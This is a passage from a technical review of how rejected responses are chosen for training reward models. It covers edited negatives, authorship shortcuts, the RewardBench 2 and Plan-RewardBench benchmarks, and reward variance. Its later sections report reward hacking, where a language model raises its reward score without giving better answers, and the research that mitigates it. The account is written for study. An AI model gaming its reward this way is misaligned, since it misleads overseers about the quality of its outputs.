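Crome also depends on how capable the editing model is. Each edit is in effect an extra label from a strong language model, and RRM uses no such labels. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B did the editing, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench, again with reward models that read both responses together. The remaining lead shows that the method works with a weaker editor, as Srivastava and colleagues argue, but Crome lost more than half of its lead on reWordBench.

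The editor can also list the wrong attributes. Format belongs on the list when a user asks for a table, but it is also a standard example of a shortcut. If Gemini lists format for a prompt where it doesn't matter, Crome will create pairs that teach the shortcut it is meant to remove. Crome uses another prompt to check the list for consistency. The filter offers less protection because it tends to keep mislabelled pairs, as with RRM.

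### Using a later step from the same solution

Agrawal and colleagues avoid edited text because a reward model might exploit superficial signs of editing. PRISM, their method for scoring solution steps, uses genuine mistakes and misplaced later steps as rejected steps. A misplaced step needs no rewriting, so it has the same author and style as the correct step. Having another model write wrong steps would take extra generation and checking.

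They wanted to correct reward models' tendency to accept wrong steps. In PRM800K, a widely used training set, 73% of steps are correct, although only 14% of solutions are correct throughout. The reward model they started from, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, accepted 69% of the incorrect steps in the PRMBench benchmark.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting wrong work is worse than rejecting correct work. Suppose a share $p$ of sampled solutions is correct, and a checker accepts a share $a$ of the wrong ones and rejects a share $b$ of the correct ones. If best-of-N picks among the accepted solutions, the chance that its choice is correct approaches

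$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)\,a}$$

as $N$ grows. When $a$ is 0, the limit is 1 however many correct solutions the checker rejects. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that wrong rejections only slow the search, but this holds only when $a$ is 0. If the checker makes both kinds of mistake, wrong rejections lower the limit too.

They trained on pairs of steps with the Bradley-Terry loss. They discarded pairs that the model ranked incorrectly and gradually introduced the harder pairs among the rest. RRM and Crome filter out the easy pairs instead. The table shows the effect of the loss separately from that of the added steps.

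| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| Pairs from existing labels | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 |
| The same, with harder pairs later | 60.6% | 7.2% | 67.3 |
| Added steps, each labelled separately | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

The added steps helped little when the model learned from each step separately, and much more when it compared them in pairs. A stricter threshold would also accept fewer wrong steps and reject more correct ones, but Agrawal and colleagues found a better trade-off across a range of thresholds. As a rough illustration, if these error rates applied to whole solutions, 20% of which were correct, the limit on best-of-N accuracy would rise from 26% to 32%, or to 34% if the model did not also reject more correct solutions.

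PRISM also improved reinforcement learning on some tests. A small language model trained with PRISM's scores solved 42.5% of the school-level problems in GSM8K, compared with 31.2% when the original Qwen model supplied the scores. Other gains were smaller, and accuracy fell slightly on two of six benchmarks.

Moving steps may create its own shortcut. The last step of a solution can serve as the rejected step at many earlier points, but the first step never can, so text that looks like a conclusion is more common on the rejected side. A model could learn to score such text lower wherever it appears, which might explain part of the rise in rejected correct steps. Some labels may also be wrong, because skipping an easy step isn't necessarily a mistake.

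### Editing the preferred response to detect shortcuts

Edits can also show which existing pairs encourage a shortcut. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the preferred response to make its presentation plainer without changing its content. Fixed rules remove headings and bullet points, delete repeated sentences, tone down confident phrases and shorten answers that are much longer than the rejected ones. If the edit changes the reward gap between the two responses a lot, the model was relying on presentation, and the method gives that pair less weight.

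Let $d$ be the original reward gap, $d_k$ the gap after edit $k$, and $f_k$ equal 1 if the rejected response now scores higher and 0 otherwise. With $K$ edits and a constant $\mu$ that sets the penalty for a reversal, the pair's weight in the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$w = \max(0.1,\;1-s), \qquad s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(|d-d_k| + \mu f_k\big).$$

If a single edit reduces the gap from 1.5 to 0.9, the pair keeps a weight of 0.4. The measure depends on the scale of the rewards, so more of the weights would fall if the model simply became more confident.

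Liu, Miao and colleagues trained Qwen3 reward models on HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where presentation favours the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4B model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8B model. These gains are sizeable, but random guessing would score 50%. The 8B model gained less than one percentage point on each of RewardBench and RewardBench 2.

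Ordinary training gave 69.0% overall accuracy on RM-Bench. Accuracy fell to 66.4% when the weights came from an untrained reward model and stayed fixed, but rose to 73.1% when they were recomputed throughout training, which took about 12% more computation. How much a pair relies on a shortcut therefore depends on what the current model has learned as well as on the text.

Training directly on edited responses also lowered scores. When Liu, Miao and colleagues added pairs that labeled the edited preferred response as better than the original rejected one, the average over three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4% or 73.8%, depending on the pairs' weight. This suggests that an edit good enough for measuring a model can be too unreliable for training it. It isn't evidence against edited rejected responses, because these pairs left the rejected response unchanged.

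The safeguards are fairly loose. An edited response must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original, or 75% for code and 85% for mathematics, and code and mathematics edits must also keep every number. An edit that dropped the word "not" would pass the token check. The method also cannot detect when presentation is part of the task. If a user asked for a table, removing it should reduce the reward gap, and the method would wrongly give less weight to a sound pair.

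### Does the model learn the fault or the edit?

A reward model trained on edited negatives could learn to recognise edited text without learning what is wrong with it. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by making simple word substitutions without a language model, then tested their models on edits that kept the caption true. The 2B model preferred the original in 51% of these pairs, so it wasn't just penalising signs of editing. The 8B model preferred the edited version in 71%, which is harder to explain but also doesn't suggest a penalty for edits.

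The kinds of edit used in training limit what a reward model learns to detect. Li and colleagues trained two models on different subsets of the same edits, one with changes that an image-matching model could detect and one with changes that it couldn't. The two were almost equally accurate on the main benchmark categories, but one scored more than 6 points higher on questions about invented details, and the other scored higher by about as much on reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, argue that attribute lists fixed in advance miss faults peculiar to a given reward model. They therefore use the reward model's own scores to steer a language model towards responses that the reward model misjudges, and train on those responses.

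A model that detects planted errors may still choose poorly among real responses. Li and colleagues' models ranked a caption above a copy with one error at least 93% of the time. Yet when the 8B model chose the best of 16 captions, between 38% and 41% of the captions it chose mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture, about the same as with random selection. A perfect selector would have kept this below 10%. The planted error lowered a caption's score by only 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations of the scores in its group, so the many other differences between 16 separately written captions could easily outweigh it.

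## Which models should write the rejected responses, and how many are needed per prompt?

Li and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer human captions to a language model's, and it seems to have learned to recognise human authors. Both captions in each pair described the same image, so sharing a prompt didn't prevent this. This can happen whenever one source writes most of the preferred responses and another writes most of the rejected ones.

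### Recognising the author

Language models have habits of wording and layout that make their text easy to identify. *Style over Substance* (2026), an audit of preference data on descriptions of emotions, used a simple classifier based on word frequencies to identify which system wrote each description. The classifier was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance. A second predictor used only the identities of the two systems in a pair to predict which description won. Its weighted F-score (a measure of accuracy) was 65.5, compared with 56.1 for a predictor that used only the descriptions' lengths. The identity-based predictor's score fell to 47.3 when the audit shuffled the systems' identities.

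Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for this effect in reward models. One of their datasets, PRISM (unrelated to Agrawal and colleagues' method of the same name), has about 57,900 preference pairs, with responses from 21 language models. They trained 25 versions of a 1-billion-parameter reward model, each on a random subset of the data, so that for any given pair, 20 versions were trained on it and five were not. They then tested which features of a pair predicted how well each of these two groups ranked it.

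Which language models wrote the two responses was among the strongest predictors of how well the reward models did on a pair. The reward models favoured responses from the language models that people tended to favour. When one of these language models had written the rejected response, the reward models did moderately worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models associated certain writing styles with quality and memorised the exceptions.

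Accuracy also dropped when both responses came from the same model, but this is weaker evidence. In PRISM, these pairs come from the later turns of a conversation, and two responses from one model are probably closer in quality. They would be harder to rank even for a reward model whose scores didn't depend on authorship. Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that all of these results are associations.

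Having one model write all the responses doesn't remove every shortcut of this kind. That was the case in the second dataset, where the reward models instead seem to have memorised the preferences of a group of less educated users. The dataset's developers had recruited almost all of these users in a separate wave.

A stronger model usually writes the better answer, so a reward model that judges responses by which model wrote them will do well on held-out pairs from the same sources. But authorship doesn't help in best-of-N, where one language model writes all the candidates.

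If model A's response beats model B's in 80% of pairs, a reward model that uses only authorship would score A's responses 1.39 higher, as with length in the earlier 80% example. Adding pairs in which the same model wrote both responses doesn't change that gap, because authorship cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. But to rank these pairs correctly, the reward model has to learn something other than authorship. The authorship gap would fall to zero only if A and B each won half of the pairs that compare them. A developer could arrange this by discarding three quarters of A's wins, but that would remove 60% of those pairs and real evidence that A is better.

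Malik and colleagues took all four responses to each prompt from the same model in the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Otherwise, a well-written response that broke the rule might be compared with a poor one that followed it, and it wouldn't be clear which should score higher. For factual questions, they found no clear difference in difficulty between taking all four responses from one model and mixing models. Using natural errors mattered more, because ordinary factual mistakes were harder for reward models to detect than those from a model instructed to make subtle errors.

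### Experts on one side, models on the other

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme case of preferred and rejected responses having different authors. Seven scholars spent about a year writing and checking answers that reflect Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. They tried prompts on several language models and kept the prompts that produced at least one unacceptable response. In 4,899 of the dataset's 5,386 preference pairs (91%), an expert wrote the preferred response and a model wrote the rejected one. Models wrote both responses in the rest.

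Always choosing the expert's answer, and guessing when there wasn't one, would rank about 95% of these pairs correctly without using the question. An expert's answer is never the rejected one, so no pair would discourage a reward model from scoring expert-sounding text higher. Experts sometimes edited a model's response instead of writing their own, so the labels don't separate expert text from model text perfectly. A language model also tidied the grammar, formatting and style of the finished answers, which may have added traces of its own style to the preferred responses.

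Sencar and colleagues used the pairs for DPO and didn't train a separate reward model. They added the experts' answers to the fine-tuning data of a 4-billion-parameter language model, then added the preference pairs to its DPO data, where the pairs made up less than 3% of the total. Three senior scholars compared the resulting models' answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model wrote each one.

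Fine-tuning on the experts' answers helped a lot. The scholars preferred the fine-tuned model in 51.3% of judgements and preferred the baseline in 14.4%. Adding the preference pairs made much less difference. The scholars preferred the model trained on both kinds of data in 28.0% of judgements and the one with fine-tuning alone in 20.9%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.166).

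Sencar and colleagues didn't test whether the model had learned to recognise expert writing, and the weak result has other possible explanations. The model had already learned to imitate the experts' answers during fine-tuning, so the pairs could add little except examples of what to avoid. The scholars' agreement on this comparison was also barely above chance, which made a small improvement hard to detect.

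### The model's own responses or a varied pool?

A reward model mostly scores one language model's output, so it makes sense to train it on that model's responses. Because each model has its own patterns, a reward model trained on other models' text may be unreliable on the responses the language model produces as it is trained to raise its score. Lambert describes the use of "on-policy" responses as an important assumption in collecting preference data, but also admits that the need for them is "not well documented". The term is looser here than in reinforcement learning, and includes responses from earlier versions or close relatives of the model.

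The argument for using several models instead is that the language model changes during training. A reward model trained only on the starting model's mistakes may not detect those of a later version. A pool of responses from several models covers more kinds of error and a wider range of quality, and developers can reuse it for their next model.

For Baichuan 2, a Chinese language model from 2023, the developers trained the reward model on responses from Baichuan 2 models of different sizes and training stages. They reported that responses from other models didn't improve its accuracy. This result may not apply to other settings, especially if the developers' test pairs also came from Baichuan 2.

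The closest thing to a controlled comparison for separate reward models comes from Malik and colleagues. They used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The Tulu preference data has 270,000 pairs, and the Skywork data has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The table gives the language model's average score on nine tasks after training, compared with 54.1 before. It leaves out three deliberately poor reward models.

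| Reward model's starting network | Preference data | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu | 59.5 to 60.7 (six reward models) |
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 59.8 to 60.4 (three) |
| Tulu | Skywork | 57.0 and 58.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 56.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 54.5 and 55.8 |

Using only the Skywork data lowered performance by roughly 2 to 3 points. Adding it to the Tulu data did not lower performance. Malik and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the Skywork prompts and those used in PPO. The two datasets also differ in size, labels and which models wrote the responses, so the experiment can't show how much the choice of models mattered.

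The Tulu data is itself a mixture of responses from Tulu and many other models. So the best results came from a mixture that included the language model's own responses. Malik and colleagues didn't test a reward model trained on those responses alone. The choice of starting network had a larger effect than the choice of data, even though Tulu and Llama Instruct were both trained from the same Llama 3.1 base model.

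Studies of DPO have compared the models that write the responses more directly, with mixed results. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a lightly trained Mistral model improved much more from responses by the far stronger Qwen2.5-72B than from its own. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been trained extensively, did better with their own responses. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that on-policy data (responses from the model being trained) helps mainly on tasks with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, and makes little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing.

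*CroCo* (2026) trained the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM on responses from a smaller model, aya-3B. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly, whereas training on EuroLLM's own responses had improved it in 10 of 14 settings. The paper concludes that the data's origin matters, not its quality. The fact that aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings when trained on its own responses supports this. But responses good enough to improve a 3-billion-parameter model may still be too weak to improve a larger one much.

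These results carry over only partly to separate reward models, which judge responses but don't have to write them.

### A lean towards the family style

A reward model seems to keep some of the preferences of the language model it starts from. Malik and colleagues collected one response from each of eight language models to each of 977 prompts, then scored the responses with reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. Because reward models use different scales, the researchers compared the rank each response received.

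Each group of reward models ranked responses from its own base model or family higher than the other groups did. The effect is small but statistically significant. Quality differences between the eight language models can't explain it, because every reward model ranked the same responses.

Reward models also favoured Tulu more when trained on the Tulu data, which contains Tulu's own responses, than when trained on the Skywork data. Within each dataset, they still leaned towards the base model.

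A reward model's bias toward responses from its own model family should mostly cancel out when a single language model writes all the candidates, as in best-of-N. The bias matters more when the reward model labels pairs from several language models. A Llama-based reward model might then prefer Llama's responses slightly too often, and any model trained on those labels could learn the same preference.

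### Cleaning up a very large pool

Developers who use other people's preference data don't choose which models wrote the responses, and they also get the data's labelling mistakes. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. They didn't write new responses, so almost all of their work was checking labels.

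The first stage produced about 1 million pairs over eight rounds. People checked a small set of labels. They could use search engines, run code and consult language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. A group of language models labelled a larger set, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. Liu, Zeng and colleagues then trained a reward model on the larger set and tested it on the human-checked one.

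The test results determined which pairs to label next. For each human-checked pair, let $p$ be the probability the reward model gave the correct label. If $p$ was 0.5 or less, the system retrieved up to eight similar pairs for labelling. Otherwise it retrieved $8(1-p)$, rounded up, so it retrieved only one for a pair that the model ranked correctly with 90% confidence.

The second stage processed tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. If the best reward model so far agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair stayed in without relabelling. Otherwise, language models judged it again. Another filter used a second reward model, trained only on human-checked labels. A pair passed this filter if its label agreed with the second reward model and with either the language models or the best reward model.

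The largest reward model trained on the result, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model. Several ablations, which remove or change one part of the process at a time, suggest that checking the labels was responsible for much of this:

- On an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve on the starting reward model, while adding checked pairs did.
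- In the first round, labels from language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and human checking raised it by 2.3.
- In a separate test of human labelling, the score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses. It reached 74.2 when they also had guidance for each pair and could use outside tools.

Some of the discarded pairs were useful too. Reversing their labels and adding them back raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 85.8% to 88.6%.

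These ablations vary the labels and the amount of data, but not the source of the responses. The second stage could preserve a bias towards certain sources. If a reward model's ranking matches the label because it favours a strong model's style, the pair stays in the data without a further check. RRM's filter has the opposite weakness. It keeps pairs whose labels its first reward model predicted poorly, so it collects wrong labels.

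### What extra responses add

With $K$ responses to a prompt, an annotator who ranks them all provides

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

preference pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. These pairs contain less information than the same number of separate judgements. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, the ranking already implies the other three results. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 4.6 bits of information, compared with 6 bits for six independent yes-or-no labels. For nine responses, the figures are 18.5 and 36. If an annotator misjudges one response badly, up to $K-1$ pairs can be wrong.

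For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model for following instructions, annotators ranked $K$ responses to each prompt, with $K$ between four and nine. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, each response could contribute to as many as $K-1$ separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. OpenAI solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaging their losses. This also saved computation, because the network processed each response once instead of once per pair.

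Many datasets don't rank all the responses. Sencar and colleagues' data has 2.4 pairs per prompt on average, and almost 96% of the prompts have exactly one preferred response, which appears in every pair for that prompt. These pairs show several ways a response can be worse than the preferred one, but not how the rejected responses compare with each other. Because the pairs repeat the preferred text, the InstructGPT developers' reason for keeping pairs together also applies here.

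### More prompts or more responses?

A developer with a fixed budget must choose between covering more prompts and collecting more responses to each. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this choice for reward models, but related work shows what the better choice depends on.

*Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026), which is about training language models, separates the error into two parts. One depends only on the number of prompts $N$, and the other also shrinks as the number of responses per prompt $K$ grows. In a simple version, with $V_p$ as the variance between prompts and $V_r$ as the variance between responses to one prompt, the error is

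$$\frac{V_p}{N} + \frac{V_r}{NK}.$$

If each prompt costs $C_p$ and each response $C_r$, the budget is $N(C_p + KC_r)$. For a fixed budget, the error is then lowest when

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{C_p\,V_r}{C_r\,V_p}}.$$

With equal variances, the best number of responses per prompt is three if a prompt costs nine times as much as a response, and one if they cost the same. A preference pair needs at least two responses. The formula is only a rough guide for reward models because it treats variation between responses as noise to average out, but a reward model learns from that variation.

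Two experiments in other fields had opposite results. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) trained search models on a fixed total number of labelled relevant passages. Training on every query with one passage each gave better top-ranked results than training on half the queries with two passages each, or a quarter with four.

*Robust Length Prediction* (2026) trained models to predict how long a language model's answer would be. On a set of school mathematics problems, seven samples for each of about 1,068 prompts worked at least as well as one sample for each of 7,473. The two setups also used different prediction methods, so the extra samples may not explain the whole result. Still, the result fits the formula, because answer length can vary widely between samples from the same prompt.

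Reward models could benefit more from extra prompts or from extra responses per prompt, depending on how much responses to the same prompt vary. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* suggests running a pilot before spending the budget, to measure the variance between prompts and among responses to the same prompt. The pilot needs only a few dozen prompts with several responses each.

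## Do better scores on preference benchmarks mean better-trained models?

Most experiments on rejected responses report within-prompt accuracy on held-out pairs. If that accuracy doesn't predict how well a reward model picks answers or trains a language model, a change to the data could add five points on RewardBench without helping with either task, or help without adding any points.

There are reasons to expect only a weak link between preference benchmark scores and better-trained models. A test of same-prompt pairs resembles same-prompt training and can't detect errors in the prompt offsets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that models that do slightly better on such a test can select worse data across prompts. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart two scores are. The test responses usually come from language models other than the one whose responses the reward model will later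 score.

### How RewardBench 2 chooses its wrong answers

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unpublished questions that people asked chatbots. Malik and colleagues chose these to avoid overlap with the benchmarks developers use for language models. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones.

| Domain | Prompts | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
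| Factuality | 475 | Answers that two AI judges both consider inaccurate |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Answers that break a rule a program can check |
| Mathematics | 183 | Incorrect solutions, verified by hand |
| Safety | 450 | Answers that comply when the model should refuse |
| Focus | 495 | Answers to slightly altered versions of the prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Incorrect answers to questions with several correct ones |

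The Focus domain consists of mismatched negatives, but they are much closer to the prompt than a randomly borrowed response would be. For example, one prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong answers discuss the bomb's effects on post-war diplomacy, the environment and American public opinion. Reward models handle such negatives well. The highest-scoring model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 98.4% on Focus but 66.3% on precise instructions, where most of the other leading models scored about 50% or less.

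Unlike ordinary pairs, the Ties domain tests how a reward model handles prompts with several correct answers. If the prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", the model should score every correct colour above every incorrect one. It also gets credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones, so a model that strongly prefers green to red loses points.

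Three wrong answers make the test harder because the correct response has to beat all of them. Guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%. A model that gets 90% of the individual comparisons right picks the correct response 90% of the time if its mistakes always fall on the same prompts, but only 70% of the time if no prompt has more than one mistake. On RMGAP, where Zhou and Li also used four responses, accuracy fell from 70% on pairs to 49% on sets of four.

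All the responses in a set still share a prompt, so RewardBench 2 can't detect offset errors either.

### Rejected plans that look like good ones

Reward models increasingly have to judge agents, which work through a task in many steps and call tools such as search or booking services. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench to test how well reward models do this. Each of its 1,171 pairs contains two trajectories, or complete records of an agent's work, for the same task with the same tools.

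About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary attempts by various language models, including their natural mistakes. Fixed rules produced another 8%, for example by dropping one of the user's constraints or repeating a failed tool call. The remaining 22% are edited negatives. To make these, a language model took a high-scoring trajectory and changed a small part of the agent's text, but left the recorded tool calls and results unchanged. The edited agent might keep using a budget that the user had since changed.

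Wang and colleagues tried to keep length from revealing which trajectory was preferred, and in most categories the preferred and rejected trajectories have nearly the same average length. Safety is an exception, where preferred trajectories average 1,219 tokens and rejected ones average 2,233. Panels of language models supplied the labels. Two people then judged 291 pairs independently and agreed well.

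The best evaluator in the study, the general-purpose model Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model that scores one trajectory at a time reached 69.2%. Models of this kind scored between 49% and 59% on safety, but that category has only 51 pairs, so a score could easily be off by 7 points or more.

Four reward models appear in the published results for both benchmarks.

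| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Plan-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 65.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 66.5% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7% | 52.8% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5% | 69.2% |

The model with the lowest score on RewardBench 2 has the highest on Plan-RewardBench, and the QRM model scores close to chance on agent tasks despite a respectable chat score. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern, but a developer who builds agents shouldn't choose among these four by their chat scores. Wang and colleagues didn't use the reward models to train or select agents, so they haven't yet shown that Plan-RewardBench scores predict anything beyond accuracy.

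### From accuracy to results

Testing whether accuracy predicts results requires many reward models and an outcome for each. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same preference data, but reversed a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the gold reward model and the other nine as proxies, or imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs of gold model and proxy.

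They wanted to measure policy regret, the quality a developer loses by optimising a language model (the "policy") against a proxy instead of the gold reward. They estimated it from the share of the possible gain that the proxy delivers:

$$\text{share} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is the average gold reward of a language model's responses, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and the other two models come from optimising against the proxy and the gold reward, respectively. If training on the gold reward raises the average by 2 points and training on the proxy raises it by 1.5, the share is 0.75.

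Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. So more accurate reward models usually gave better results, but reward models with similar accuracy could give quite different ones.

Wen and colleagues compared the results with a simple theory in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. The theory predicts how much real improvement to expect for each point of improvement in the proxy's score. They calculated this numerically, but their equations also simplify to

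$$\text{real gain per point} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac12)\big),$$

where $a$ is the proxy's accuracy and $\pi$ is the number 3.14. At 75% accuracy, half of the apparent gain is real, and at 90% accuracy about nine tenths is. All models with the same accuracy should therefore do equally well, and stronger optimisation should never make the responses worse on average.

Neither prediction held in the experiments. With one of the models as the gold reward, almost all proxies eventually lowered the gold score as $N$ grew. Systematic errors can cause this, because accuracy is an average over the test pairs, whereas optimisation favours the responses that score highest. A reward model that is wrong only about a rare kind of response can have high accuracy and still lead the language model to produce that kind of response.

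Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy was slightly more predictive when the test had five responses per prompt rather than two. The correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO, but these differences are within the variation between test sets. When the total number of responses was fixed, more responses per prompt were generally better than more prompts. When the number of human comparisons was fixed instead, extra responses helped with best-of-N but not significantly with PPO.

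The quality of the test responses mattered more than which language model wrote them. The most predictive pairs contained a very good response and a middling one for PPO, and a middling response and a poor one for best-of-N. PPO moves the language model further from its starting point, so the reward model has to score responses that are better than those at the start.

This experiment was artificial, since its reward models differed only in how many labels were wrong. In a broader test on real tasks for RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and their results on these tasks was 0.87, which leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained. The correlation was also measured across a wide range of reward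 models, so the scores could be less useful for choosing between two good ones.

The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. When a reward model's starting network and prompts suited the language model, reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 led to about the same performance after PPO. Outside that group, a reward model with a higher score could produce a worse result. Among 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on the Tulu preference data, the best one built on Llama Instruct averaged 69.4 on the benchmark and the best one built on Tulu averaged 63.5, but the Tulu language model improved more when trained with reward models built on Tulu.

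The choice of training data had a similar effect. For reward models of the same size built on Tulu, switching from the Tulu data to the Skywork data raised the best benchmark average from 63.5 to 66.7, but PPO results were worse with the Skywork data. Most of the gain in the average came from Focus, which rose from 71.3 to 93.7, while Factuality fell from 74.3 to 62.9. Across the 113 models, Factuality had the highest correlation with best-of-N results, and Focus had one of the lower ones. A developer who adds mismatched negatives could therefore raise the benchmark average through Focus without improving the language model much. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own language model rather than use the finished reward model.

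### Accurate but slow to teach

A separate problem is that a reward model can rank responses correctly but give them nearly equal scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how this affects reinforcement learning. This is a different paper from the one on explicit and implicit reward models. It defines reward variance as the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a language model's own responses to a prompt.

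Suppose a language model answers the kettle prompt with one of two sets of instructions, each about half the time, and almost never writes anything else. Two reward models score the possible responses as follows.

| Response | How often it occurs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better instructions | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Weaker instructions | 50% | 6 | 9.6 |
| Goldfish poem | Almost never | 0 | 0 |
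| Reward variance | | 4 | 0.04 |

Both models use a scale from 0 to 10 and order all three pairs correctly, so both are 100% accurate. They would make the same choices in best-of-N sampling.

In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each response has an adjustable number, its logit, that determines how likely it is. One step changes the logit by the learning rate times the response's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. With a learning rate of 0.1, model A changes the two logits by $0.1 \times 0.5 \times (\pm 2) = \pm 0.1$, so the probability of the better instructions rises from 50% to 55%. Model B changes the logits by only ±0.01, so the probability rises to 50.5%. Most of model B's score range separates instructions from poems, which doesn't help train the language model. Training mainly on mismatched negatives could plausibly produce a reward model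 like this.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power $-1/3$, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the lower limit on training time 10 times higher. They also prove, for a simplified language model, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with a very inaccurate one is fast. Since the variance depends on which responses the language model writes, the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another.

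Some algorithms divide the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, which would make models A and B equivalent in this example. With a real reward model, this division would also magnify any noise in the small differences. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions hold with GRPO, a common algorithm whose original version includes this division.

They tested the theory by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, Pythia, on prompts from UltraFeedback, with an existing reward model as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on the same prompts but varied the share of prompts for which Pythia had written both responses. For the other prompts, they used UltraFeedback's response pairs, which other language models had written. They labelled all the pairs with the gold reward. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing the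 gold scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Pythia pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% Pythia pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% Pythia pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% Pythia pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No Pythia pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

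The perfectly accurate reward model improved the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one proxy worked better than the gold reward itself, which had a variance of only 0.256. With longer training, the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse.

After one pass, the improvement in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The negative correlation may not hold in general, because it comes from six reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. In a further experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most but not the gold reward, because the model was inaccurate.

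The table also provides evidence about which models' responses to use as the rejected ones. A benchmark of other models' responses would favour the reward model trained with no Pythia pairs, but that model was the least accurate of the five trained models on Pythia's responses, which it would have to score. Razin and colleagues found that such reward models were poor at training language models and tended to lead to reward hacking, where the language model raises its score without giving better answers. Using Pythia's responses for 75% of prompts instead of all of them barely reduced accuracy on Pythia's responses and raised accuracy on other models' responses by 10 points. This is better controlled evidence for including the language model's own responses than the comparison of Tulu and Skywork data, because the prompts and the labeller stayed the same.

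### Retraining on the exploits a language model finds

If a language model exploits a reward model, a natural remedy is to collect the responses that exploit it, label them as rejected and retrain the reward model. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, for a model that writes replies in clinical counselling. They had trained their reward model on the preferences of clinical psychologists.

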